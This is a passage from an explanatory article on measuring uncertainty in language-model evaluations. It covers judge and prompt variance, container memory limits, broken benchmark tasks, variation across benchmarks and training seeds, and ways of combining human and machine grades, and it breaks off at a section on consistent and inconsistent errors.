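Messing also compared ways to use a fixed budget. The best plan was to add questions until all 200 were in use, then add prompts. At large budgets, its typical error was half that of a plan that asked each question three times with one prompt. Some of that advantage comes from the 200-question limit, since an evaluator with more questions could keep adding them for longer.

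### How far to trust the shares

Messing's linear model assumes that the effects of items, prompts and judges add together, that only pairs of them interact, and that the random effects are independent and normally distributed. For right-or-wrong grades, Messing considers a linear model adequate when the average is between 30% and 70%, but the safety rate here is 94%.

The alternative to a linear model is one that adds effects on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), as the generalized linear mixed models used by NIST do. Suppose one judge is more lenient than another by one unit on this scale. If the stricter judge rates a response safe 50% of the time, the lenient judge does so 73% of the time. If the stricter judge's rate is 99%, the lenient judge's is 99.6%. The log-odds model treats both gaps as the same difference in leniency. In a linear model, the gaps are 23 and 0.6 percentage points,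 so part of the difference in leniency is counted as disagreement about particular responses.

The shares can therefore move between rows of the safety table when the model changes. According to Messing, switching to log-odds generally preserves the order of the sources but not their exact sizes. So the finding that the choice of judge matters more than the wording of the prompt is more reliable than the 43.8% figure.

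In simulations that broke the assumptions in several ways, the projected variances were wrong by at most 9% on average. When Messing took estimates from one simulated model and used them for another with a different level of noise, the projections were off by 55% to 154%, although the recommended change to the design was wrong in only 9% to 13% of cases. A pilot should therefore use the model that the evaluator wants to test.

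The pilot can be small. In the study of political texts, a $16 pilot with 30 items and three prompts ranked the main sources of variance in the same order as the full $75 experiment. It underestimated the variance of the average by 25.5% when judges gave ratings from 1 to 5, and came within 5.8% when they chose between two texts. With only three prompts, Messing's simplest 95% intervals contain the true value 80% to 90% of the time. Setting the intervals by simulating new data from the fitted model corrects this.

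### Thresholds, rankings and picking the best set-up

A judge's leniency matters most when a company compares a score with a fixed threshold. If the same judge grades two models, its leniency raises both scores and cancels out of the difference. Shared effects like this therefore don't change a ranking made under one prompt and one judge, but the ranking can still be wrong if the judge gives higher scores to one model's style or the prompt suits one model better. Repeating the test does not remove these biases because, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* explains, the effects of a given pairing of prompt and grading model are the same in every run.

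Developers can also exploit noise by trying many versions and reporting the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which Messing cites, found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Messing calculated how much a developer would gain by reporting the best score from 27 equally good versions. Arena scores use the Elo scale, on which a higher rating means a higher expected share of wins.

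With one judge and one prompt, the highest scorer among 27 equally good models would lead by 56 Elo points, so it would appear to win 58% of votes against an equal model. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce the lead to 32 points, or 55% of votes. On the ordinary leaderboard, which relies on human votes, the lead would be 45 points.

### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

For coding agents, the test machine is part of the set-up. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Each task runs in a *container*, an isolated environment with its own share of the machine's memory and processing power. The benchmark recommends resources for each task, and Anthropic's system had been shutting down any container that exceeded them, even for a moment. The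 benchmark's official leaderboard uses a more lenient system.

Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same agent software and tasks under six resource limits.

| Resource limit | Tasks that failed because of the test system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| Unlimited | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

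The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the limit had no effect. Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. The score changed little because most of the agents that crashed were not on track to reach a correct solution.

Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while system failures fell by only 1.6 points, so more than 2 points of the gain must have come from tasks where the system had not been failing. With more memory, agents could install large software packages or run demanding tests. On one statistics task, some models used up the memory installing standard data-science tools before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and could succeed within the tight limit.

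Anthropic also varied the memory for 227 problems from SWE-bench, with ten attempts at each. The score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline. If scores varied between runs as much as Bjarnason and colleagues typically measured on similar problems, the standard error of that difference would be about 1 point. The evidence for an effect on SWE-bench is therefore weaker, although scores rose with each increase in memory.

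### When to average and when to report separately

Averaging scores across options makes sense when a user would accept any of them as an equally good version of the same test. Two rewordings of a question usually meet this condition. Messing counts prompts as equivalent only if they contain the same instructions, require the same output format and allow the same amount of reasoning. Prompting a model to answer immediately tests something different from letting it reason first, so the average of the two scores doesn't measure performance under either prompt.

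Brief memory spikes that shut down a container are noise for someone who wants to know how well a model writes code. A strict memory limit rewards solutions that use little memory, while having no limit rewards agents that make good use of a large machine, so the two set-ups are different tests. A company whose machines have little memory should look at the score under a strict limit, even if it is lower. Changing the limit could also change the ranking of models that start a task in different ways.

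Judges can disagree too much for their average to be useful. When Messing asked three models to choose between pairs of political texts, Claude Haiku chose the first text 5% to 15% of the time, GPT-4o 22% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55% to 71%. Messing calls the overall figure of 34% a numerical average of three incompatible answers, and recommends finding out what is wrong with the scoring instead of widening the interval.

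Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources each task is guaranteed and a higher limit at which the system shuts the task down. The two should be close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. A noisy benchmark can satisfy this rule too easily. The score rose by about 2 points when resources were tripled from the recommended level (p = 0.40). That implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the real gain could be 5 points or more. A better rule would require enough runs to show that the difference is smaller than a stated amount, such as 1 point.

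Some causes, such as the time of day, are harder to control. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates changed over the day, probably because busy servers responded more slowly, but they did not measure the effect. Running a test at several times of day and on several days would average over it. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the set-ups are documented and match.

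### Broken tasks

A wrong answer key gives the same wrong grade in every run, with every prompt and on every machine. Such errors add nothing to the variation between repetitions, so none of the methods above can detect them.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 software tasks. Like SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark takes tasks from the history of real projects and grades each solution by running tests. An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, and the engineers 249 (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates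 that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The audit found four main faults. Some tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, so they rejected working solutions. Some instructions left out whole requirements that the tests checked, and others were misleading about the required behaviour. The fourth fault, tests that checked too little, raises scores by letting incomplete work pass.

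The best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The agents and researcher judged that only about 30 tasks had tests that check too little, so at least about 26 of the broken tasks the model passed had other faults. It may have guessed the missing details correctly or seen the projects' public code in training.

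The usual 95% interval for this score runs from about 77% to 83%. The model's pass rate on the sound tasks could be from 73% to 100%, depending on how many of the 200 broken tasks it passed. Removing the broken tasks and recalculating the score would narrow that range, but running the benchmark again would not.

OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation to use SWE-Bench Pro. The number of broken tasks may be higher than either count, because the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that the filter flagged. The engineers judged that the tests checked too little in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. This fault is easy to miss in a list of failed attempts, because wrong solutions can pass these tests.

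## Asking whether a result holds on other benchmarks and retrained models

A benchmark with no faulty tasks can still favour one model because of the kind of task it contains. Before claiming that model A is better than model B at mathematics in general, an evaluator has to ask whether the result would hold on other mathematics benchmarks. Similarly, a developer who claims that a new training method works has to ask whether the result would hold if the models were trained again. Sampling new answers from the same models, or new questions of the same kind, does not show how much results vary between benchmarks or training runs.

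### Ten tasks give ten observations

Many evaluations use a *suite*, a collection of benchmarks whose scores are averaged into one. Each benchmark is often called a task, although it contains many questions. If the claim is about tasks outside the suite, each task in the suite counts as one observation, however many questions it has.

Suppose a suite has ten tasks with 500 questions each. Model A leads model B by 2 points on average, and the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the average lead is 5/√10, or about 1.6 points. With only ten observations, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, so it runs from −1.6 to 5.6 points. Because this interval includes zero, the result does not establish that A would lead on other tasks.

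More questions per task would hardly help. If both models score near 50%, the lead on one 500-question task has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which accounts for about 5 of the observed variance of 25. The other 20 is real variation between tasks.

| Claim | Standard error | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A leads on new questions from these ten tasks | 0.7 points | 2.8 |
| A leads on other tasks like these | 1.6 points | 1.3 |
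| A leads on other tasks, with unlimited questions in each of the ten | 1.4 points | 1.4 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point lead across tasks, the evaluator would need about 49 tasks.

*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) makes this comparison with real data from 21 speech-recognition models and 50 languages. When the researchers redrew only the speakers, the better model stayed ahead in at least 97.5% of draws for 201 of the 210 pairs of models. When they redrew the languages too, the number fell to 183, which left 27 doubtful pairs instead of 9.

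Another approach uses only the order of the models on each task. This stops one unusual task from dominating the result, but it ignores the size of each lead. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that make predictions from tables of data, follows a method that Janez Demšar proposed in 2006. The method ranks the models within each data set, averages the ranks and tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. With two models, the simplest test of this kind counts wins on tasks, as McNemar's test does for questions. If A wins on seven of ten tasks, the p-value is 34%, and if it wins on nine, the p-value is 2%.

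All these calculations treat the tasks as a random sample, although suite builders usually choose benchmarks because they are well known or easy to run. Tasks can also overlap, and three similar mathematics tests provide less information than three unrelated tasks. To account for this overlap, *Olmo 3* (2025) grouped benchmarks that ranked 70 other models in similar ways, then averaged scores within each group.

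### Intervals for an average over tasks

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) shows two ways to calculate an interval for an average over tasks, using VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks, as the example. One is to bootstrap the questions within each task and average the 19 accuracies. The best model averaged 68.0%, with an interval from 67.8% to 68.1%.

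That narrow interval applies only to the same 19 tasks. To support a claim about other image tasks, each bootstrap draw would also have to resample the tasks.

The second method is a *Bayesian hierarchical model*. It assumes that a language model's success rates on different tasks come from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the tasks together. This pulls unusual results on small tasks towards the language model's results on other tasks. The fitted distribution can also predict results on a new task. But Longjohn and colleagues fit each language model separately, so comparing two of them on new tasks would require allowing for tasks that are hard for both.

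The prior can determine a hierarchical model's result. In one of their simulated examples, two models answer 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions on three tasks. Model B gets 115 right on the first task and model A gets 100, but they tie on the other two. The bootstrap interval for the difference includes zero. The hierarchical model's interval correctly puts B ahead, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. But its prior assumed success rates of about 52.5% for B and 50% for A, with as much weight as 4,000 questions per task, so it would favour B even on the two tasks where the models tied.

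A benchmark's ranking also depends on how its tasks are weighted. The model in sixth place on VTAB came first when tasks about the structure of images, such as judging an object's orientation, had a large enough weight. Rescaling the scores on each task reversed the order of the top two models. A confidence interval doesn't cover such choices, because different weights define a different average. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) found that a leaderboard is harder to game when it ranks models by their average win rate, because a developer has to improve on a wider range of tasks.

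Wang advises against a plain average when benchmarks differ greatly in size, because a noisy benchmark of about 100 questions can obscure the result from one with 10,000. The alternative is to divide the lead on each benchmark by its standard error, add the results, and divide the sum by the square root of the number of benchmarks. In the ten-task example this gives 2.8, the same as the first row of the table. The method combines evidence efficiently, but it does not account for how the result might change with a different choice of benchmarks.

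### How much rankings change between benchmarks

*Kendall's tau*, a common measure of agreement between two rankings, is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. The average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, so they agreed on about 76% of model pairs. Benchmarks of similar skills did not always agree much better. The two mathematics benchmarks, for example, had a tau of 0.55.

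Some of this disagreement came from differences in how well each model's training had prepared it for a particular test. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it, the average tau rose to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Rankings made after this extra training are useful to someone who plans to train a model further for a specific job, but less relevant to someone who will use the model as it is.

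Scoring rules can also make benchmarks disagree. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that both test how well models score vulnerabilities and identify attackers. Their rankings of the same ten models had a tau of 0.29 for the first skill and 0.24 for the second. The benchmarks differed in how they extracted answers and which alternative names they accepted. For unrelated rankings of ten models, tau has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so these results are hard to distinguish from no agreement.

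Strong and weak models tend to be easier to place than those in between. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which ranked 13 models from least to most safe, one model stayed between 11th and 13th place across benchmarks and scoring methods, while a model adapted for finance, which ranked near the middle, moved across a span of nine places. Rankings can also change within one benchmark. Zheng and Yang (2026) found in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* that changing the mix of questions often reversed leads of less than a point between models from different families.

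Benchmark results are related closely enough that *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) could use a model's scores on five benchmarks to predict its scores on others, with a median error of 3.9 points. When two models' scores on a benchmark differed by at least 2 points, the predictions put them in the right order with a median accuracy of 88% across benchmarks. Such predictions can show roughly how capable a model is, but they can't settle a lead of 1 or 2 points on an untested benchmark.

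### Using more benchmarks with fewer questions each

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculate how many benchmarks and questions a leaderboard needs. They analysed nine agent benchmarks using generalizability theory, the method that Messing applied to judges and prompts. Their measure of reliability is

**variance in lasting ability / (variance in lasting ability + error variance),**

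where lasting ability is the part of a model's performance that carries over to other benchmarks, questions and agent software. For a fixed total number of questions, the error variance has three parts:

**software/(number of agent programs) + benchmark/(number of benchmarks) + question/(total number of questions).**

As in Messing's formula, each word stands for a variance. The benchmark term covers the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on a particular benchmark. Spreading the same number of questions over more benchmarks reduces this term, but adding questions to one benchmark does not.

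With the same total number of questions, the projected reliability was about 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for nine. By the formula, error variance is about 1.3 times the variance in lasting ability with one benchmark and a third of it with nine. These figures imply that benchmark-specific strengths contribute about as much variance as lasting ability does when only one benchmark is used.

The full set of evaluations cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that using about 14 questions from each of the nine benchmarks would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71. That would be enough for a rough ranking of models across different kinds of agent work, but often not enough to tell neighbouring models apart.

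They also checked their estimates of lasting ability against four benchmarks they had left out. The average tau was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of the original scores. Part of the improvement may come from correcting for missing results, since only nine of the 54 models had attempted all nine benchmarks. The check is also fairly easy, because two of the four are closely related to benchmarks in the original set. Three of the comparisons used only six or seven models.

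### Training the same model again

Training starts from random numbers and usually presents the data in random order. A *training seed* controls these choices, so changing it produces a different model from the same data and method. If a developer trains one model on data set A and another on data set B, some of the difference between the models may come from the seeds.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values, each set by a different *seed*. They tested 21 *checkpoints*, or saved copies, from each training run on 13 benchmarks. This table compares the standard deviation between seeds with the usual standard error from the questions, both in percentage points.

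| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU, answering with a letter | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, choosing by the answer's text | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

In Madaan and colleagues' results, the standard deviation between seeds is larger than the standard error for five of the 13 benchmarks. They concluded that variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval, but they compared one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors.

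This supports Wang's warning that a training seed can affect many answers at once. If the seed changed each answer independently, the standard deviation between seeds could not exceed the usual standard error. On MMLU, the models were still close to random guessing when they had to answer with a letter. Comparing the probabilities of the answers' full text instead raised accuracy from 26% to 37% and reduced the variation between seeds by more than half.

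In later papers, the variation between training runs also depends on the kind of training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with new seeds and tested the resulting models on 1,000 fixed questions. Scores varied between runs by about twice the ±3.4 points that the researchers had expected from question sampling. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) compared three versions of a model that differed only in the data for the last 10% of training. Their scores varied by more than a point on some tasks, but the standard deviation of their ten-task average was only 0.1 points. Repeating the whole training would probably produce more variation.

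A paired comparison can help here too. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models with and without an extra first stage, using the same three seeds for both. The average score without the extra stage ranged from 54.0 to 54.5, and adding the stage raised it by 1.7 to 1.9 points for every seed. But on a grammar test the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so someone who used only one seed could have concluded either that the stage hurt or that it helped.

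### Signal and noise

Training a large model ten times is usually too expensive. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper measure to identify which of 30 benchmarks are useful during development. They define *noise* as the standard deviation of a model's scores over the last few checkpoints of one training run, divided by its average score. *Signal* is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similarly sized models, divided by the group's average score. The *signal-to-noise ratio* is signal divided by noise. Suppose the group's scores range from 30% to 42%, and a model whose average score matches the group's has a standard deviation of 1.2 points across its last few checkpoints. The ratio is then 12 / 1.2 = 10.

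To test whether noise between checkpoints can stand in for variation between seeds, the researchers trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, changing the starting values in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Across benchmarks, noise between the last checkpoints correlated closely with both kinds of variation, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. This shows that benchmarks with more noise between checkpoints also tend to vary more between retrained models, but not that the standard deviations are equal. Checkpoints from one run share a seed, so averaging them cannot remove the effect of a lucky seed.

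The researchers then tested whether the signal-to-noise ratio predicts good decisions. They used models of several sizes trained on 25 data sets. For each pair of data sets, they checked whether the better one for small models was also better for models with 1 billion parameters. The ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the order held. Signal alone and noise alone were poor predictors. A benchmark is of little use unless scores differ enough between models and each model's score stays fairly steady between checkpoints.

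Scoring answers on a finer scale than right or wrong often improves the ratio. *Bits-per-byte* measures how much probability a model gives to the text of the right answer, so it can show progress before the model starts getting answers right. On a set of mathematics problems, the bits-per-byte scores of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the order of the larger models for 90% of pairs, up from 51% with right-or-wrong grading. On HellaSwag, the figure rose from 74% to 95%. It did not improve on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

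Heineman and colleagues also found that 16 of MMLU's subtasks had a higher ratio than the full benchmark and gave slightly better decisions. They suggest that a low ratio may indicate poor questions, because ten of the 20 subtasks with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since MMLU has 57 subtasks and an overlap of about seven would be expected by chance. A high ratio also doesn't show that a benchmark measures the intended ability.

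*Olmo 3* used the ratio to choose its benchmarks. It replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where possible, and left the code benchmark CRUXEval out of the average, where its noise would have obscured the other results. It also dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between mostly answering "yes" and mostly answering "no". If 60% of the right answers are "yes", such a switch can change the score by up to 20 points, however many questions there are.

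### Choosing between finished models or training methods

Heineman and colleagues argue that error bars based on questions miss variation between checkpoints. Their example is BoolQ, which has little question-based noise but large changes in score between checkpoints. Wang objects to judging whether a difference is significant by the variation between training seeds. His reason is that two models that differ only in their seeds can have truly different abilities, for example if one training run fails. A test of those two models should then find a significant difference, even though they were trained with the same method.

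Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seeds. If the seeds made no real difference, about 5% of pairs should differ significantly at the usual threshold. The share was higher than that on Natural Questions and lower on HellaSwag. The table from Madaan and colleagues suggests the same pattern. If the standard error of a difference is about the same as that of one score, as Wang found for many benchmarks, about 22% of pairs would differ significantly on Natural Questions and only 0.2% on HellaSwag. The share can fall below 5% because the test allows for the variation that comes from drawing new questions, while these models all answer the same ones.

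The two views apply to different decisions. Suppose a developer trains one model on data set A and another on data set B, and the second leads by 1.3 points on Natural Questions. For these two finished models, the standard error of the difference is about 0.53 points, so the lead is about 2.5 standard errors. The second model is probably better at questions of this kind, and a company choosing between the two should prefer it, whether it is better because of its data or its random seed.

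The developer may instead want to know which data set to use for the next model, which will have a new seed. Variation between seeds gives the difference between two single training runs a standard deviation of 0.60 × √2, or 0.85 points. The same lead is only 1.5 standard deviations, which is weak evidence that data set B is better. If the developer also wants the result to hold for new questions, the standard error is √(0.85² + 0.53²), or about 1.0 points. This is slightly too large, because the two figures partly count the same variation.

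| Decision | What the repetition changes | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two finished models for a known kind of question | Questions and answers | Paired standard error |
| Choose between two finished models for a wider range of work | Benchmarks as well | Standard deviation of the lead between benchmarks, divided by the square root of their number |
| Choose data or a method for the next model | Training seeds, and questions if the claim extends beyond the benchmark | Standard deviation between seeds, combined with the paired standard error for new questions |
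| Choose benchmarks for small experiments | Checkpoints and model size | Signal-to-noise ratio |

Repeating the training gives the clearest answer to the developer's question. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of preparing web text by training five models with 400 million parameters on each version. The average scores on a combined benchmark were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004 between seeds. The difference is about five standard errors, and the worst model from the first group beat the best from the second. If the standard deviation between seeds were 0.6 points, as on Natural Questions, a developer would need about six training runs for each data set to reliably detect a 1-point difference. *ReScraper* repeated the training only at its smallest model size because of the cost, so its results at larger sizes come from single runs.

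## Using one kind of uncertainty to estimate the other

Per-answer confidence and score noise are different quantities, but an evaluator can sometimes use data collected for one to estimate the other. Each use depends on a condition the evaluator has to check.

| What the evaluator has | What it can help to estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of the right option | A score without run-to-run noise | The model answers with one letter and no written reasoning |
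| Confidence in ungraded answers | Accuracy on those answers | The confidence is calibrated for those questions |
| Many machine grades and a few human ones | Accuracy, with a narrower interval | The human-graded answers are a random sample of all the answers |
| Variation in an item's result across repeats or set-ups | Which items are doubtful | The errors vary from one repeat to the next |

### Scoring by probability

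When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, evaluators usually draw one letter and grade it 1 or 0. Miller recommends using the probability the model gives the right letter as the grade instead. If that probability is 0.7, the question adds 0.7 to the total. This is the average grade the model would earn over an unlimited number of draws, so the long-run score does not change and the run-to-run noise disappears.

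Removing run-to-run noise leaves only the variance across questions in p, the model's probability of answering correctly. In Miller's example, where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this cuts the variance by two thirds, as much as unlimited repeated answers would. With 200 questions, the standard error falls from 3.5 to 2.0 points. It falls by more in a paired comparison, which contains the run-to-run noise of two models. If the two models' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 4.6 to 2.0 points.

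This method does not require the model's confidence to be calibrated, because p is the probability that the model writes the letter marked correct in the answer key. A model that gives 99% to a wrong letter gets almost no credit.

Several tokens, such as "B" and "b", may stand for the same option, so the evaluator should add their probabilities. The order of the options can change the probabilities, and therefore the score. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2024), in *Are You Doubtful?*, averaged the probabilities over ten random orders for each question.

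The method does not work when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The probability of the final letter then depends on that reasoning, which has usually already determined the answer. Reading the probability after one chain of reasoning removes only the randomness in choosing that letter, so an evaluator still needs repeated answers.

### Accuracy from average confidence

If a model's confidence is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so a company could estimate how often its system answers users' questions correctly by averaging the system's confidence, without grading any answers.

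Current models' stated confidence is often too inaccurate to estimate their accuracy on a benchmark. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. All eight were overconfident on average, by up to 59.6 points. Even Claude Sonnet 5, the best-calibrated model in a separate text-only test, overstated its accuracy by 10.1 points. With 1,000 answers, the standard error of a model's average confidence is at most 1.6 points, so the average can be precise but far from the model's actual accuracy.

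An evaluator can first use graded examples to correct the confidence numbers. Suppose a model labels each answer "high" or "low" confidence, and grading shows that 83% of the high group and 35% of the low group are right. If a new batch has 30% high and 70% low labels, the estimated accuracy is 0.3 × 83% + 0.7 × 35%, or 49%. But the model could give the same mix of labels on harder questions, where the two groups are right only 70% and 25% of the time. The true accuracy would then be 38.5%.

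Collecting more ungraded answers cannot solve this problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar result for prediction sets. Without an assumption that links the old data to the new, ungraded inputs cannot show how the right answers have changed. The problem also occurs in practice. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy estimates based on confidence got worse on naturally different data. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a method that learned to correct token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities on different mathematics data.

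A safer approach is to use confidence only to choose which answers to grade. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, into groups by confidence. They graded a random sample from each group and weighted the results by group size. This gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy even if the confidence numbers are badly wrong. With 200 graded answers, the estimate's typical error was 2.46 percentage points, against a true accuracy of 80.54%.

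By the usual formula, grading 200 answers at random without any groups would give an error of about 2.8 points. Grouping therefore reduced the grading needed by roughly a fifth, but this depended on grading more answers from the larger groups. Grading equal numbers from every group gave a typical error of 4.56 points, which is worse than ignoring confidence and grading at random. The estimate also describes only the answers from one run and does not account for new answers or new questions.

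### Combining human and machine grades

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few human grades with many cheap machine grades, which can come from a language-model judge or a confidence score. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give an estimator that we can rearrange as

**estimate = H + λ × (M_rest − M_graded).**

H is the average human grade. M_graded is the average machine grade on the answers that people graded, and M_rest is the average machine grade on all the others. λ sets the weight given to the machine grades.

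Suppose people grade 200 answers and find that 70% are right. A judge model accepts 78% of the same answers and 80% of 2,000 others. The judge accepts too many answers, but the 2-point difference between its acceptance rates suggests that the 200 answers were slightly worse than the others. Weighting this difference by λ = 0.73 gives an estimate of 70 + 0.73 × 2, or about 71.5%.

The judge's leniency cancels because it raises both machine averages. If people grade a random sample, the two machine averages are equal in the long run, so the correction averages zero for any fixed λ. The estimate is then unbiased however poor the judge is. With the best λ, the variance falls by a share of

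**ρ² × U/(L + U),**

where ρ is the correlation between human and machine grades, L is the number of answers that people graded and U is the number of others. In the example, ρ = 0.7 would lower the variance by 45% and the standard error from 3.2 to 2.4 points. When U is much larger than L, the method saves a share of about ρ² of the human grading.

Gao and colleagues tested this on six sets of machine translations that already had human ratings. They hid most of the ratings, estimated the difference between pairs of translation systems, and compared the results with the full data. When they used only GEMBA, a rating method based on a language model, nominal 95% intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined GEMBA and human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

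The guarantee is weaker with few human grades. In the researchers' simulations, the standard test could then produce too many false positives. A permutation test, which compares the observed result with results obtained by randomly reversing the signs of the data, was more reliable. Using the same human grades to choose λ and to calculate the interval can also make the interval too narrow, and Gao and colleagues did not correct for this.

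The savings depend on how well the machine grades match human ones. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of people's preferences between chatbot answers. If we simplify by assuming that wins and losses are evenly split, ρ is about 0.37 and the saving is only about 13%.

In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains. They combined judge scores, stated confidence and comparisons with other models to estimate accuracy within groups of questions, such as those of the same difficulty. On eight benchmarks, this made the estimates 2.73 to 11.03 times as efficient. By their formula, an 11-fold gain requires the signals to explain at least 91% of the variation in correctness within a group. Signals that strong are plausible for mathematics problems a judge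 can solve itself, but unlikely for work on which people disagree.

### Two ways to correct a judge

Choi and colleagues are less optimistic about judges. They had eight models judge each other's answers, and only 6 of the 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro would have saved human grading, even under ideal conditions, while none would have on MMMU-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human grades as grading the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered correctly about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate.

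Their method corrects for the judge's errors in a different way. Suppose a judge accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is a, the judge accepts a share q = sa + f(1 − a) of all answers, so

**a = (q − f)/(s − f).**

This method uses the human grades only to estimate s and f. With s = 90%, f = 20% and a = 50%, it needs as many human grades as direct grading. Prediction-powered inference with the same judge needs about half as many because it also uses the share of right answers in the human-graded sample.

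That extra information is misleading if the graded answers come from a different source. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that some estimates become biased when the graded and new data differ in accuracy. Suppose 80% of the graded answers for the same judge are right. Among them, about 95% of the answers the judge accepts are right, as are 33% of those it rejects. Applying these rates to a new batch in which only 50% of answers are right would give an estimate of 67%. The formula above gives the correct 50%, provided the judge still accepts the same shares of right and wrong answers. That formula is therefore the better choice for old graded data, while prediction-powered inference is better when people can grade a random sample of the new answers.

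### Variation as a warning of error

Variation across repeated results can also show which items need checking. In one study, Messing had language models judge which country each of 50 responses about state institutions favoured. He tested 45 combinations of prompt, judge and temperature against the majority vote of nine people. Accuracy tended to be lower on items whose results varied more across these set-ups (correlation −0.68, 95% interval −0.80 to −0.51). Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80% accuracy, compared with an average of 76.3% for a single set-up.

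Part of this correlation is arithmetic. With two possible labels, the variance of an item's label is a(1 − a), where a is the share of set-ups that match the human majority. When a is above 50%, higher accuracy means lower variance. But items that nearly every set-up gets wrong also have low variance. The nine people agreed only moderately, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable judgements. High variation is a good reason to send an item to a person, but a reviewer should also check a random sample of the stable items.

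A model's uncertainty about a question can also help predict how hard people will find it. Zotos and colleagues predicted the share of students who would answer correctly, using the text of each question, the probabilities that several models gave to the answer options, and how sensitive the models were to the order of those options. The uncertainty measures improved predictions considerably on three sets of exam questions. The method needs some questions with known student results for training.

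### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency. For a pass-or-fail grade with success probability p, the failure rate splits into two parts:

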